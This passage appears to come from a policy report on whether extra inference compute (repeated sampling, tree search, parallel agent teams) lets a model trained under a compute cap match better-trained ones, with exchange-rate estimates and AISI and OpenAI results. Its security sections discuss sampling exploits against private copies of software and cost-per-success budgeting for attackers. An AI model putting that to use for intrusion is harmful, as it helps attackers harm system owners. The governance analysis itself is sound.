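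When the team set the penalty for submitting a wrong program at four times the reward for a right one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared. Models solve the easy exercises within a few tries, so programs that pass on later attempts come mostly from hard exercises, where a larger share of passing programs are wrong. If the penalty is high enough, it is best not to use the model at all.

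Iyengar repeated part of this work in 2026 with 17 models and found that a strong model's wrong programs pass the tests more often, because its mistakes are subtler. The original tests passed 31% of GPT-4o's wrong programs, compared with 1.5% of those from Vicuna-7B, a weak model. This is compatible with the earlier result because a strong model makes so few mistakes that most of its passing programs are still right. Someone who switches to a better model can't assume that the old tests will catch mistakes as reliably as before.

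Adding more judges doesn't always help either. In Iyengar's data, a third of 11,015 wrong answers to MATH problems got past at least six of eight model judges. Taking the majority of nine judgements instead of one made almost no difference on MATH, but with 64 attempts it raised success by 4.8 percentage points on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions where the judges' mistakes overlapped less.

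With a learned scorer, more attempts can even make results worse. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain this by looking at the highest scores. Suppose right answers score better on average, but the scores of wrong answers are more spread out. In a small batch the top score probably belongs to a right answer. In a huge batch it belongs to whichever wrong answer the scorer misjudged most badly. If both sets of scores follow normal distributions, the wrong answers catch up at roughly

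n = exp[(μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²)]

attempts, where μ is the mean score, σ is the standard deviation, and c and w stand for correct and wrong. If right answers score one point higher on average and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, this happens at about seven attempts. If they are 1 and 1.25, it takes about 3,000.

These ceilings depend on the verifier, so they can move. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model answer each question 100 times on four mathematics, science and general-knowledge benchmarks. Its first answer was right 68.4% of the time, majority voting reached 72.2%, and selection by a leading reward model reached 72.7%. Coverage was 91.9%. Their method, Weaver, reached 87.7% by combining 33 reward models and judges, with more weight on those it estimated to be more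 accurate. None of the 33 had more than 72 billion parameters, and a cap that applies to each model separately would not count their combined training compute.

Weaver may not work as well everywhere. When Iyengar reused its published scores with a slightly older Llama model, picking the top-scored answer reached up to 93% accuracy on MATH problems but only about 43% on GPQA, where asking one judge did better.

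### Tree search

Independent attempts waste work on tasks with many steps, because one early mistake can spoil everything that follows. Suppose a proof takes ten steps and the model gets each step right half the time. A complete attempt succeeds with probability 0.5^10, or about one in 1,000, so the model writes roughly 10,000 steps per success.

Tree search checks a solution while it is being built. The model proposes several possible next steps, and a scorer rates each partial solution. The search program continues from the most promising ones and returns to the others if those fail. In the ten-step proof, a scorer that always recognised a right step would reduce the work to about 20 steps, two tries at each. If the scorer also let through 10% of wrong steps, each accepted step would be right 91% of the time, and a full run of ten would succeed 39% of the time. With a proof checker to test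 the finished runs, the model would need about 47 steps per success, still about 200 times fewer than with independent attempts. If the scorer couldn't tell right steps from wrong ones, the search would gain nothing.

Game-playing programs relied on search long before language models did. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) describes how IBM's chess computer Deep Blue examined over 100 million positions per second and used handwritten rules to discard bad lines. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo used one neural network to propose moves and another to score positions. It reached superhuman level while examining far fewer positions than Deep Blue. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, combined both roles in one network.

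This has been harder to do with language. A Go position has a limited number of legal moves, and every game ends with a clear winner. A half-finished argument can continue in countless ways, and it is often unclear whether it is on the right track. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues note that trained scorers for language models have often overfitted, working on their training examples but not on new ones, and have taken a lot of compute to run. A reasoning model that drops one approach for another is already doing a loose form of search, but a separate search program can explore many branches at once.

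### Copies that share their work

A model can also reuse work across parallel attempts. Voting keeps only the final answers, as *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (2026) points out, so a correct partial result in a failed attempt is lost. The model can instead read all the attempts and write a combined answer, or copies of the model can exchange results while they work.

In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the second approach with Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. They used 12 long tasks that a program could score, including formalising a large mathematical proof, speeding up code for AI chips, and exploiting a flaw in a browser. Each copy of the model worked for 12 hours. In teams of ten, the copies could post and read notes on a shared forum but had no manager or assigned roles.

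With 100 copies split into ten teams of ten, the best team beat the best of 100 separate copies on 10 of the 12 tasks, and scored 27% higher on average. The largest difference was on the mathematical proof, where the best separate copy scored 19.0 out of 100 and the best team 54.8. On the browser task, the teams did 17% better. Ten teams of ten also beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where the two were compared, by 8% to 30%.

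Wang and colleagues explain this with a short formula. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of N independent results is expected to be about

μ + σ√(2 ln N)

when N is large. Sharing notes raises μ, while having more independent results raises N. Because the last term grows so slowly, a user loses little by having ten teams instead of 100 separate copies. On a machine-learning task called Graph Node Classification, single copies averaged 52.1 points with a standard deviation of 11.8, and teams averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. For small N it is better to use exact values, which put the best of 100 results about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean and the best of ten about 1.5. That predicts about 82 points for separate copies and 92 for teams, an advantage of 13%. The measured advantage was 17%. A single team of 100 gives only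 one result, so it gains nothing from N, and its average score was lower than that of a team of 64 on all four tasks.

Doubling a single copy's working time from six hours to 12 raised the average on the same task only from 52.0 to 52.7, while pairing two copies for six hours, which used the same compute, raised it by 5.4 points. Teams helped less when a stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, worked on tasks that were easy for it, because single copies already scored near the top.

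If 100 copies of the 27-billion-parameter model each generated 100 tokens per second for the full 12 hours, they would use roughly 1/40,000 of a 10^24 cap, not counting the compute used to process their input.

### Which tasks are most exposed

Repeated sampling and search can do most to get around a training cap when the chance p that one attempt succeeds is small but not negligible, and a cheap check rarely passes wrong answers. Formal mathematics fits these conditions best because a proof checker almost never accepts a false proof. A user can keep sampling for as long as the money lasts, provided the formal statement matches the question. Programming comes close, especially when the only goal is to make a program fast or when there are thorough tests. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, likewise identify mathematics and code as the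 areas where extra inference can replace the most training.

In some computer security tasks, an attacker can run a candidate exploit against a private copy of the target software and see whether it works. A failed attempt has almost no consequences, so the argument for stopping after five attempts, which assumes that mistakes have serious consequences, doesn't apply. Sampling helps less against a live system, where failed attempts may alert the defenders.

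Making many attempts helps least on tasks that lack a quick, reliable check. No test suite can check a long-term political strategy or a forecast for the next decade, so a user with 1,000 versions has to choose by voting or by a model's opinion. Laboratory work can be checked reliably, but slowly. If an experiment takes a week and each proposed design has a 1% chance of working, finding one that works takes 100 weeks on average when the experiments run one after another. More laboratories would shorten the wait, but more inference compute would do so only if it produced better designs. A good simulator could replace many of the experiments, but it could also pass designs that don't work in reality.

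## How much inference replaces how much training

Anyone who sets a training cap has to estimate how well a capped model could perform if its users used large amounts of inference compute on each task. Researchers express this as an exchange rate between the extra inference compute and the training compute it replaces at equal performance. For example, if a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs 20 times as much inference to reach the same score, replacing one order of magnitude (a factor of ten) of training compute takes 1.3 orders of magnitude of inference compute. Most published estimates lie between one and two orders of magnitude of inference for each order of magnitude of training, but they hold only over a limited range.

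### Curves of equal performance

Imagine a chart with training compute on the horizontal axis and inference compute per task on the vertical axis, both logarithmic. A line joins all the combinations that score 70% on some benchmark. In its middle stretch the line slopes down to the right, because a better-trained model needs less inference. If α orders of magnitude of inference replace β orders of magnitude of training there, then a model trained with T and run with I performs as well as one at

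(T × 10^−β, I × 10^α)

and α/β is the exchange rate. Further left the line turns upwards until it is vertical, and further right it flattens out, so the whole curve is shaped like an L.

On the vertical part of the curve, no amount of inference makes up for the missing training. The model may lack a fact it needs, its chance of success per attempt may be close to zero, or its verifier may pass too many wrong answers. The model may also be too small. Research that MIRI cites found that models below a critical size never learn rare and complex tasks, even from unlimited data, because common tasks take up their capacity. On the flat part, more training no longer reduces the inference needed, because a language model has to write at least the answer and a game program has to examine at least one position.

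The exchange rate compares ratios, so it doesn't show how much larger the reduction in training compute is than the extra compute for each answer. For example, if two models are trained with 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, both at 20 tokens per parameter, the larger has about 290 billion parameters and uses about 6 × 10^14 FLOP to write a 1,000-token answer. If the smaller needs 20 times as much to match it, it uses about 10^16 FLOP more per answer but 9 × 10^24 FLOP less in training. The smaller model uses more compute in total only after about 800 million answers.

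A company with many customers therefore has good reason to train more. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* calculates that if training and inference compute trade off one to one, a developer minimises total compute by spending equally on the two. Someone with a single valuable task has no such reason, and can keep adding inference compute for as long as it helps.

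### The first measurement, on a board game

An early estimate of how much inference compute can replace training compute comes from Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces, each aiming to connect opposite sides of a board. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero, a method that learns a game entirely by playing against itself and uses tree search to choose moves. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots from different points in training and measured their strength by having them play one another. On the 9 × 9 board, Jones also varied the size of the search from one position per move to 512. As the search grew, each snapshot's strength rose along an S-shaped curve and then levelled off.

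Each tenfold increase in training compute cut the search needed for the same playing strength by a factor of about 15, or 1.2 orders of magnitude, until the search was down to a single position. Jones had thought that search took much less compute than training and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. The likely explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them.

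Jones tested only a narrow range of inference compute, though. Going from one position to 512 adds 2.7 orders of magnitude of inference, which at Jones's rate would make up for cutting training compute by a factor of about 200. Hex, like Go, also suits search much better than language does.

### Estimates for language models

In 2023, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI collected evidence on several techniques that trade training compute for inference compute, or the reverse. The table shows the largest trade they thought each technique allowed. It uses their estimates as Epoch AI reproduces them, converted from orders of magnitude into factors.

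| Technique | Factor in training | Factor in inference |
|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more text | 16 | 5 |
| Tree search | 40 | 40 |
| Pruning (removing less useful parameters) | about 10 | about 10 |
| Repeated sampling, expensive checks | 10 | 28 |
| Repeated sampling, cheap checks | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Chain of thought | no estimate | no estimate |

The general rule in the 2023 work was that adding one to two orders of magnitude of inference compute saves about one order of magnitude of training compute. Combining techniques extends the range. Pistillo and Villalobos later put the usual limit at two to three orders of magnitude more inference for a saving of about two in training. For mathematics and code, they estimated that five to six orders of magnitude more inference could save three to four in training, slightly more generous than the 2023 table, where six saved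 three. They also warned that estimates of such savings rest on experiments not designed to measure them. The 2023 work gave no figure for chain of thought, which became the main method of inference scaling a year later.

A direct test came from Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*. They gave 500 competition mathematics problems to a version of Google's PaLM 2 that they had trained to revise its answers and to score steps in a search. They compared it with a model that had about 14 times as many parameters and answered each problem once. The comparison held the amount of training text fixed and gave both models the same total compute for training and use together, so the smaller model could spend on inference what it had saved in training. If M is the ratio of the models' sizes, and R is the number of tokens generated in use divided by the number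 of training tokens, the smaller model can multiply its inference by

M + 3(M − 1)/R

The factor of 3 arises because training takes 6N FLOP per token and generation takes 2N. With M = 14, the smaller model gets about 258 times its usual inference compute when R is 0.16, 63 times when R is 0.79, and only 16 times when R is 22.

Snell and colleagues sorted the problems into five levels of difficulty by how often the smaller model solved them in 2,048 attempts. On easy and medium problems, the smaller model with extra inference compute generally beat the larger model when usage was light. On the hardest problems, extra inference helped very little, and more pre-training was a better use of compute. The comparison favoured the smaller model by leaving out the compute used to estimate each problem's difficulty.

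The results on the hardest problems matter most for a cap on training compute. When a user has only one problem, R is close to zero and the formula allows an almost unlimited inference budget, so the only real limit is the vertical part of the curve. Snell (2026), in *Moving Computation From Pretraining to Test-time*, still considers training and inference compute not quite comparable one to one, because long inference keeps users waiting and a model that treats each question separately repeats work across related questions.

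Some later results look far better for small models. In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025), a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters and a well-chosen search method beat the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on two sets of competition mathematics problems. Small models in the study used 100 to 1,000 times less total compute than the large models they beat. They also used less inference compute, so they were not trading more inference for less training. Much of the advantage must come from better search or better training, which could also benefit a large model.

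### Models built for sampling

All these estimates assume a fixed model, but a developer under a cap could design one for heavy inference. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) worked out the best design in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*. Using 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters, they fitted formulas for performance as a function of the number of parameters N, training tokens D and attempts k. They then fixed the training compute, 6ND, and the inference compute per token position, 2Nk, and looked for the best N.

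A smaller model is weaker on each attempt but can make more attempts with the same compute. With 140 billion FLOP per token position, a 70-billion-parameter model can make one attempt and a 1-billion-parameter model can make 70. The best choice turned out to be a much smaller model, trained on far more than the conventional 20 tokens per parameter. In a follow-up test, models trained this way beat conventionally proportioned models at equal compute and kept their advantage after fine-tuning.

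Roberts and colleagues measured coverage, so their result depends on someone being able to recognise the right answer. They also used simple tasks and models far smaller than any a treaty would restrict. If the result holds for large models, exchange rates measured on ordinary models underestimate what a developer can achieve under a cap.

### Reasoning models in 2026

The most direct evidence on reasoning models is an analysis from August 2026 by Fernando Ruiloba Portilla, written during a fellowship at MIRI. It combines test runs from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, which record each model's score and the number of tokens it wrote, with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. It covers four benchmarks:

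- GPQA Diamond, 198 science questions on which experts with doctorates score 65%, according to Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations*
- the 2025 AIME
- Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions
- a test of reasoning over long documents

Ruiloba Portilla divided the runs on each benchmark into eight bands by number of tokens and averaged the ten best scores in each band. To compare models with different amounts of training, Ruiloba Portilla also grouped them by training compute, using bands half an order of magnitude wide from 10^22 to 10^27 FLOP.

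Models with more training scored higher at any given token budget. Among the models released in each half-year, scores rose with the number of tokens and then levelled off. The levelling-off point moved up over time on every benchmark except the long-document test, with the best-scoring models tending to use more tokens each half-year. The gain from each increase in tokens showed no consistent trend across half-years. Newer models therefore start from a higher score and can use a larger budget, but their returns still diminish.

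These plateaus don't prove that any particular model had stopped improving. Each curve joins the scores of different models, so it can flatten because the models that generate the most tokens are inefficient. When AISI varied the token budgets of individual models on cybersecurity tasks, it found gains beyond 10 million tokens.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, open models released on the same day, allow a cleaner comparison. The larger model took about nine times as much compute to train. The data include both models at low and high reasoning effort. The larger model scored higher at every token budget, but which model gained more from extra tokens depended on the task. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, the larger model gained 5.15 times as much as the smaller from the same proportional increase in tokens. The smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, which tests how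 an agent deals with a simulated customer.

The comparison suggests that inference replaces training less well on harder tasks, although Ruiloba Portilla concludes the opposite at one point. The larger model's extra gains were mostly on the harder benchmarks, and a small model can't catch up by generating more tokens if the large model gains more from each one. This agrees with what Snell and colleagues found on the hardest mathematics problems.

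### Checking the 2026 rate

The analysis's main result is that cutting training compute by one order of magnitude requires about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference, a factor of 25. This estimate comes from GPQA Diamond, where models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens to score 70% and models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million. But 1.6 million is only about 14 times 111,300, or 1.16 orders of magnitude, so by its own token counts the analysis overstates how much inference is needed to replace training.

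Tokens also cost less on a smaller model. Each takes about 2N operations, and if two dense models have the same number of training tokens per parameter, N grows with the square root of training compute. The model with a tenth of the training then has about 3.2 times fewer parameters, and the ratio of inference compute is

14.4 / 3.2 ≈ 4.5

On these assumptions, a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs only 4.5 times as much inference compute to perform as well, or about 0.66 orders of magnitude more. This estimate leaves out the compute for processing earlier text, which adds more for the model that writes more.

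Real models may not differ in size by this much. The larger gpt-oss model took nine times as much compute to train as the smaller. But both use only some of their parameters for each token, 5.1 billion for the larger and 3.6 billion for the smaller, according to OpenAI. That is a ratio of 1.4, and dividing by 1.4 instead of 3.2 gives a factor of about 10. If the models use the same compute per token, the factor stays at 14. A reasonable range is therefore 4.5 to 14, below the headline figure of 25.

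The training figures are even less certain. Each band is half an order of magnitude wide, so models from two bands nominally ten times apart could differ by a factor of anywhere from 3 to 32. The estimates behind the bands can also be wrong. The estimate for gpt-oss-120b is 4.94 × 10^24 FLOP. With 5.1 billion active parameters, the formula C ≈ 6ND implies about 160 trillion training tokens, more than four times the 36 trillion in the Commission's example. The estimate is probably several times too high, which is enough to put a model in the wrong band. The ninefold ratio between the two models is more reliable, because OpenAI reports that the smaller one needed almost ten times fewer chip-hours.

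The token counts are also totals for a whole benchmark. The benchmark has 198 questions, so 1.6 million tokens is at most 8,100 per question. A rate measured at that scale is weak evidence of what happens at a million tokens per question.

### From 10^24 to 10^27

Ord gives an example that would make MIRI's proposed cap look weak. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP, right at the cap, might use 10,000 times more inference compute and perform like a model trained with 10^27. The example probably rests on a rule of thumb from an earlier version of the paper, Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*:

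effective orders of magnitude = orders of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of inference

With a multiplier of 0.7, four orders of magnitude more inference compute count as 2.8 orders of magnitude more pre-training compute, which brings the model to 10^26.8, close to 10^27. Ord took a range of 0.5 to 1 for the multiplier from Jones and from Villalobos and Atkinson, which would put the model between 10^26 and 10^28.

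A 10,000-fold increase in inference is feasible in terms of compute. A model that normally writes 1,000 tokens would write 10 million, which would still take only a tiny fraction of the compute used to train it. Ord also points to OpenAI's o3, which used 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model, o1-mini, without reaching a plateau. Brown and colleagues showed with small Llama models that, on problems with a reliable check, coverage (the share of problems solved by at least one attempt) can keep rising up to 10,000 attempts.

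But o3 and o1-mini are different models, so the comparison doesn't show a single model making good use of a 10,000-fold increase. Ord concedes that many techniques plateau however much compute they are given, and doubts that a GPT-4-level model could use most of a 100,000-fold increase. The first version of the paper said that inference scaling threatened to break the use of training thresholds, but the later version says, more cautiously, that it complicates their use.

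The estimates by technique also cast doubt on the example. The usual limit of about two orders of magnitude of training would bring the model only to the equivalent of 10^26 in training compute. For mathematics and code, the 2023 table allows three orders, but this requires a million times more inference instead of 10,000 times more. Ruiloba Portilla also argues that the plateaus weaken Ord's case, but that regulators should still allow for some jump in capability.

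Neither side has the measurement needed to settle the question. The 2026 data exclude repeated sampling with selection, the method best able to use a 10,000-fold increase, and rely on estimates of training compute. Ord extrapolates a rate across four orders of magnitude, a range nobody has measured on one model. A proper test would give a model trained with about 10^24 FLOP increasingly large inference budgets and the best available method for choosing among its attempts, then compare it with a model trained with 10^27 FLOP. For now, the example is plausible for tasks whose answers can be checked easily and strictly, and unlikely for most others. Better compute extrapolation would make it more plausible.

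### The margin a cap needs

Suppose a government wants to keep everyone below the capability that 10^26 FLOP of training gives at ordinary inference budgets. It has to set the cap lower than 10^26 by whatever factor of training extra inference can replace. If users of a capped model spend F times as much inference compute as the better-trained model would need, and the exchange rate is r orders of magnitude of inference for each one of training, that margin is

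F^(1/r)

as long as the model has not reached a plateau. The table applies this to each estimate.

| Estimate | Inference that replaces 10× training | Margin for F = 100 | Margin for F = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, Hex | 15× | 50× | 2,500× |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, general rule | 10–100× | 10–100× | 100–10,000× |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, mathematics and code | 18–100× | 10–40× | 100–1,600× |
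| Ord's rule of thumb | 27× | 25× | 630× |
| Ruiloba Portilla, headline | 25× | 27× | 720× |
| Same data, corrected, equal cost per token | 14× | 53× | 2,800× |
| Same data, corrected, smaller model 3.2 times cheaper per token | 4.5× | 1,100× | 1.2 million× |

Snell and colleagues' comparison gives no general rate for replacing training compute with inference compute. It implies that extra inference can stand in for at least a 14-fold increase in training compute on problems that the smaller model can sometimes solve, but for much less on the hardest ones.

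The last column shows why extending a rate indefinitely is unreliable. In the bottom row, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would match one trained with 10^30, based on tests that used a few thousand tokens per question. On most tasks, gains plateau and the real margin is much smaller. A factor of about 100 in training compute, the usual limit that Pistillo and Villalobos give, is a reasonable working figure for those tasks. For mathematics, code and other work that a program can check, their limit rises to between 1,000 and 10,000, but reaching it takes 100,000 to a million times more inference.

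With a margin of 100, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would hold most capabilities to roughly the level of a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. Holding them to the 10^24 level would take a cap of 10^22 FLOP, where MIRI's draft only begins to require approval and monitoring. At 20 training tokens per parameter, that cap allows a model of about 9 billion parameters. A margin of 1,000 to 10,000 would lower the cap to between 10^21 and 10^20 FLOP, which allows models of about 3 billion to 0.9 billion parameters.

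A training cap applies to a whole model, so it can't have one margin for programming and another for political strategy. Drafters who mainly fear automated discovery of software exploits would need the larger margin for programming, which would ban many models that pose little danger in other areas. They would also have to revisit the margin, since the number of tokens that models can use well has grown on most benchmarks in the 2026 data.

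## What large inference budgets have achieved

Researchers mostly estimate the exchange rate between training and inference compute by comparing different models. To measure what a larger inference budget does for one model, evaluators have to run that model repeatedly and change only the budget. The few tests of this kind show large gains in computer security and mathematics, where a model can often check its own work, and almost none on some other tasks.

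### o3 on ARC-AGI

The first well-known case dates from December 2024, when the ARC Prize foundation tested an early version of OpenAI's o3 on its ARC-AGI benchmark at two budgets. Each ARC-AGI puzzle requires the solver to work out a rule from a few coloured grids and apply it to a new one. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* gives scores of 75.7% at the smaller budget and 87.5% at the larger one. For the 400 public puzzles, programmer Simon Willison's *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* gives 82.8% and 91.5%. The smaller budget came to $6,677 for the 400 puzzles, or about $17 each. The larger one used about 172 times as much compute and allowed 1,024 attempts at each puzzle.

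Nobody outside OpenAI knows what the larger budget cost. ARC Prize first estimated about $3,000 per puzzle, which is close to 172 times $17. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* reported that ARC Prize later raised this to perhaps $30,000, because it thought the price of o1-pro, another OpenAI model, was a better guide. The factor of 172 is more reliable, since it compares amounts of compute and doesn't depend on prices.

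The result is now mainly of historical interest. The new estimate put its cost above the leaderboard's $10,000 limit, so ARC Prize removed it, and OpenAI said that the o3 it eventually released was not the version tested. Still, in the test, using 172 times the compute roughly halved the share of puzzles that o3 failed to solve in both sets.

### Two kinds of returns

METR's July 2026 note on measuring AI ability deals with curves that keep rising. If a model's score levels off at a low budget, one number describes it well enough. If the score is still rising at the largest budget tested, evaluators also need to know how fast it rises, and the note describes two common patterns. Log-linear returns are the straight line on a log-x chart, where every tenfold increase in spending adds the same number of points. With power-law returns, every tenfold increase multiplies the score by the same factor.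 If x is the amount spent, a power law has the form

score = c × x^e

Suppose an AI agent is trying to make a program run faster. With $10 it doubles the program's speed, and with $100 it makes the program four times as fast as the original. If returns are log-linear, $10,000 will make it eight times as fast. If they follow a power law, $10,000 will make it 16 times as fast. Testers who stopped at $100 couldn't tell which to expect.

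Because a success rate can't exceed 100%, the note suggests looking at the failure rate for tasks that a model either solves or fails. Going from 90% to 99% success then counts as much as going from 99% to 99.9%, because each step removes nine-tenths of the failures. The choice of scale can change predictions substantially. If o3's gains on ARC-AGI were log-linear, another 172-fold increase in compute would have raised its score from 87.5% to 99.3%. If the failure rate followed a power law, the score would have reached only 93.6%. Results at two budgets are too few to show which pattern holds.

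Testing models at only one budget can also mislead a regulator about which is more capable at larger budgets. The invented model from earlier scores 30% at $1 per task and gains 15 points with each tenfold increase in budget. A second model that scores 40% at $1 but gains only five points with each tenfold increase would be level with the first at $10. At $1,000, the first would score 75% and the second 55%.

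Evaluators also cannot always get the curve from a single long run by recording the score at earlier points. An agent that expects to work for a week may spend the first day preparing, and so score lower at the end of that day than an agent told it had only one day.

METR has proposed comparing AI agents with people at equal cost. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which an agent and a human achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value only below that budget. The first results came from the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and The Decoder called them underwhelming.

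### Seven benchmarks at rising budgets

The broadest measurements come from AISI's *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026), which tested six models that Anthropic and OpenAI released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model attempted every task ten times, with a limit of 5 to 30 million input and output tokens per run. When the text grew too long for the model to process, a summary replaced the earlier part. The model could submit up to 999 answers per run. In half of the runs, the model received feedback after each submission on whether the answer was right, and in the other half it received only confirmation that the answer had been saved.

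The table compares the usual budget in published tests with the largest budget in the AISI study. The last column gives the average gain per tenfold increase in budget, since some of the ranges are much wider than others.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
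| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software projects) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that raising budgets beyond the usual level would improve scores little on the two software benchmarks. That may be too pessimistic for TerminalBench. The largest budget there was only 1.4 times the usual one, and over that range scores were rising almost as steeply as on FrontierMath. The study treats a curve as flat if the last doubling of the budget adds less than about 0.3 points, equivalent to one point per tenfold increase. By that test, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at the largest budget.

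On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early while newer ones mostly kept improving, but the sample had only 12 problems, so the average gain is very uncertain. The plateau was clearest on HealthBench, where all six models stopped improving within 16,000 tokens, even though they went on to use hundreds of times more.

A run on a task with a right or wrong answer counted as a success if any submission was right, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. On HealthBench, the models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. Someone who needs a single final answer would get less than these scores suggest, unless a verifier can pick out the best submission. Feedback made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where further submissions added 25.2 points if the model was told whether it was right and 9.3 points without that feedback.

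In other ways the tests probably understate what a determined user could achieve, because the methods were deliberately simple and the same for every benchmark. McFadyen and colleagues also found that results depended on how a model used its tokens. Splitting a budget among several separate runs worked best on the medical and exam questions, and least well on tasks where the model had to act in a computer environment and build on its earlier steps.

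AISI notes that a recent model used up to a billion tokens on MirrorCode, an Epoch AI benchmark in which a model rebuilds an existing program from scratch. The model made progress that earlier models could not, on work that would have taken an engineer weeks.

### Security tasks at up to 100 million tokens

The study also used AISI's computer security tests. In 71 of them, a model has to find a hidden piece of text in a deliberately vulnerable system, and finding it immediately confirms success. Ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026 attempted these tests with up to 50 million tokens per run. All ten were still improving at that limit.

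AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier study with the security company Irregular, reported close to log-linear gains, with each doubling of the token budget adding about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times more tokens than evaluators usually allowed. With a limit of 50 million tokens, the average run cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60. Processing 50 million tokens with the 90-billion-parameter example model would take about 9 × 10^18 FLOP, or nine millionths of a 10^24 cap, not counting the extra computation for long texts.

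AISI also expresses these results as time horizons. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For the best recent models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon from about two hours to 14. For one model it went from around 40 minutes to four hours. The 20-fold increase in tokens therefore lengthened the horizon six or seven times, or roughly fourfold for each tenfold increase. The same gains look much smaller when measured by the success rate on a fixed set of tasks, because a model that has already solved the short tasks can add only a few points by solving the longer ones.

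Some tasks need a minimum budget. AISI's largest test in the study, The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with less than 30 million tokens. Five models tried it with budgets of up to 100 million tokens, and three were still making progress at the end. The oldest of the five, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, had levelled off at a low score, and the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, at a high one.

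AISI cautions that the samples in its earlier study were too small to give precise success rates, and that it couldn't fully separate the contribution of the models from that of the software around them. Models in the tests also received confirmation when they succeeded, which a real target might not provide.

The most cost-effective budget is often smaller than the one with the highest success rate. Irregular measures this by the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose runs costing $2 succeed 1% of the time, runs costing $10 succeed 20% of the time, and runs costing $60 succeed 30% of the time. A success then costs $200, $50 and $200 respectively. Beyond $10, most of the extra money prolongs runs that have already gone wrong. An attacker would do better to start a new run, except on tasks that no $10 run can finish.

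### OpenAI's mathematics results

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, which show how much a single run can now produce. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the resulting manuscripts into 372 groups of related results, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers*. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) reports that the company used a single prompt for most problems. By the Xena Project's count in November, about 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check.

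OpenAI described the inference behind these results only by comparison with ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive chatbot service. Most results took, on average, about as much compute as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. If all 4,000 problems had used that much, the total would have been 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours for each of the 372 groups. The actual total could be higher or lower, because the three-hour figure covers the successes and the failures may have run for a different length of time.

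Three hours of ChatGPT Pro is hard to convert into FLOP because OpenAI has not published the numbers needed. One chain of thought at 100 tokens per second would produce about a million tokens in that time, which would take the 90-billion-parameter example model about 2 × 10^17 FLOP. A model that used a trillion parameters for each token and ran 100 chains at once would need about 2 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a thousand times more. Even the larger figure is 0.02% of a training cap of 10^24 FLOP.

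The more important gap is that OpenAI has not disclosed the model's training compute, so outsiders can't tell whether the results came mainly from better training or from long reasoning. The results also don't show that a model trained under a cap could match them by reasoning for longer. Such a model might need ten times the inference, or it might be on the vertical part of the curve, where no amount would be enough. OpenAI also reported only one typical budget, so outsiders can't tell how many of the remaining problems the model would solve with 30 hours on each instead of three.

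OpenAI has published a more useful measurement for a single problem, a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among a set of points. One of its models disproved the conjecture in May 2026, and the company showed how the model's chance of doing so changed with the amount of inference compute. A similar curve for the 4,000 problems, along with the training compute, would be some of the best evidence available on what a training cap can prevent.

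### When spending was not enough

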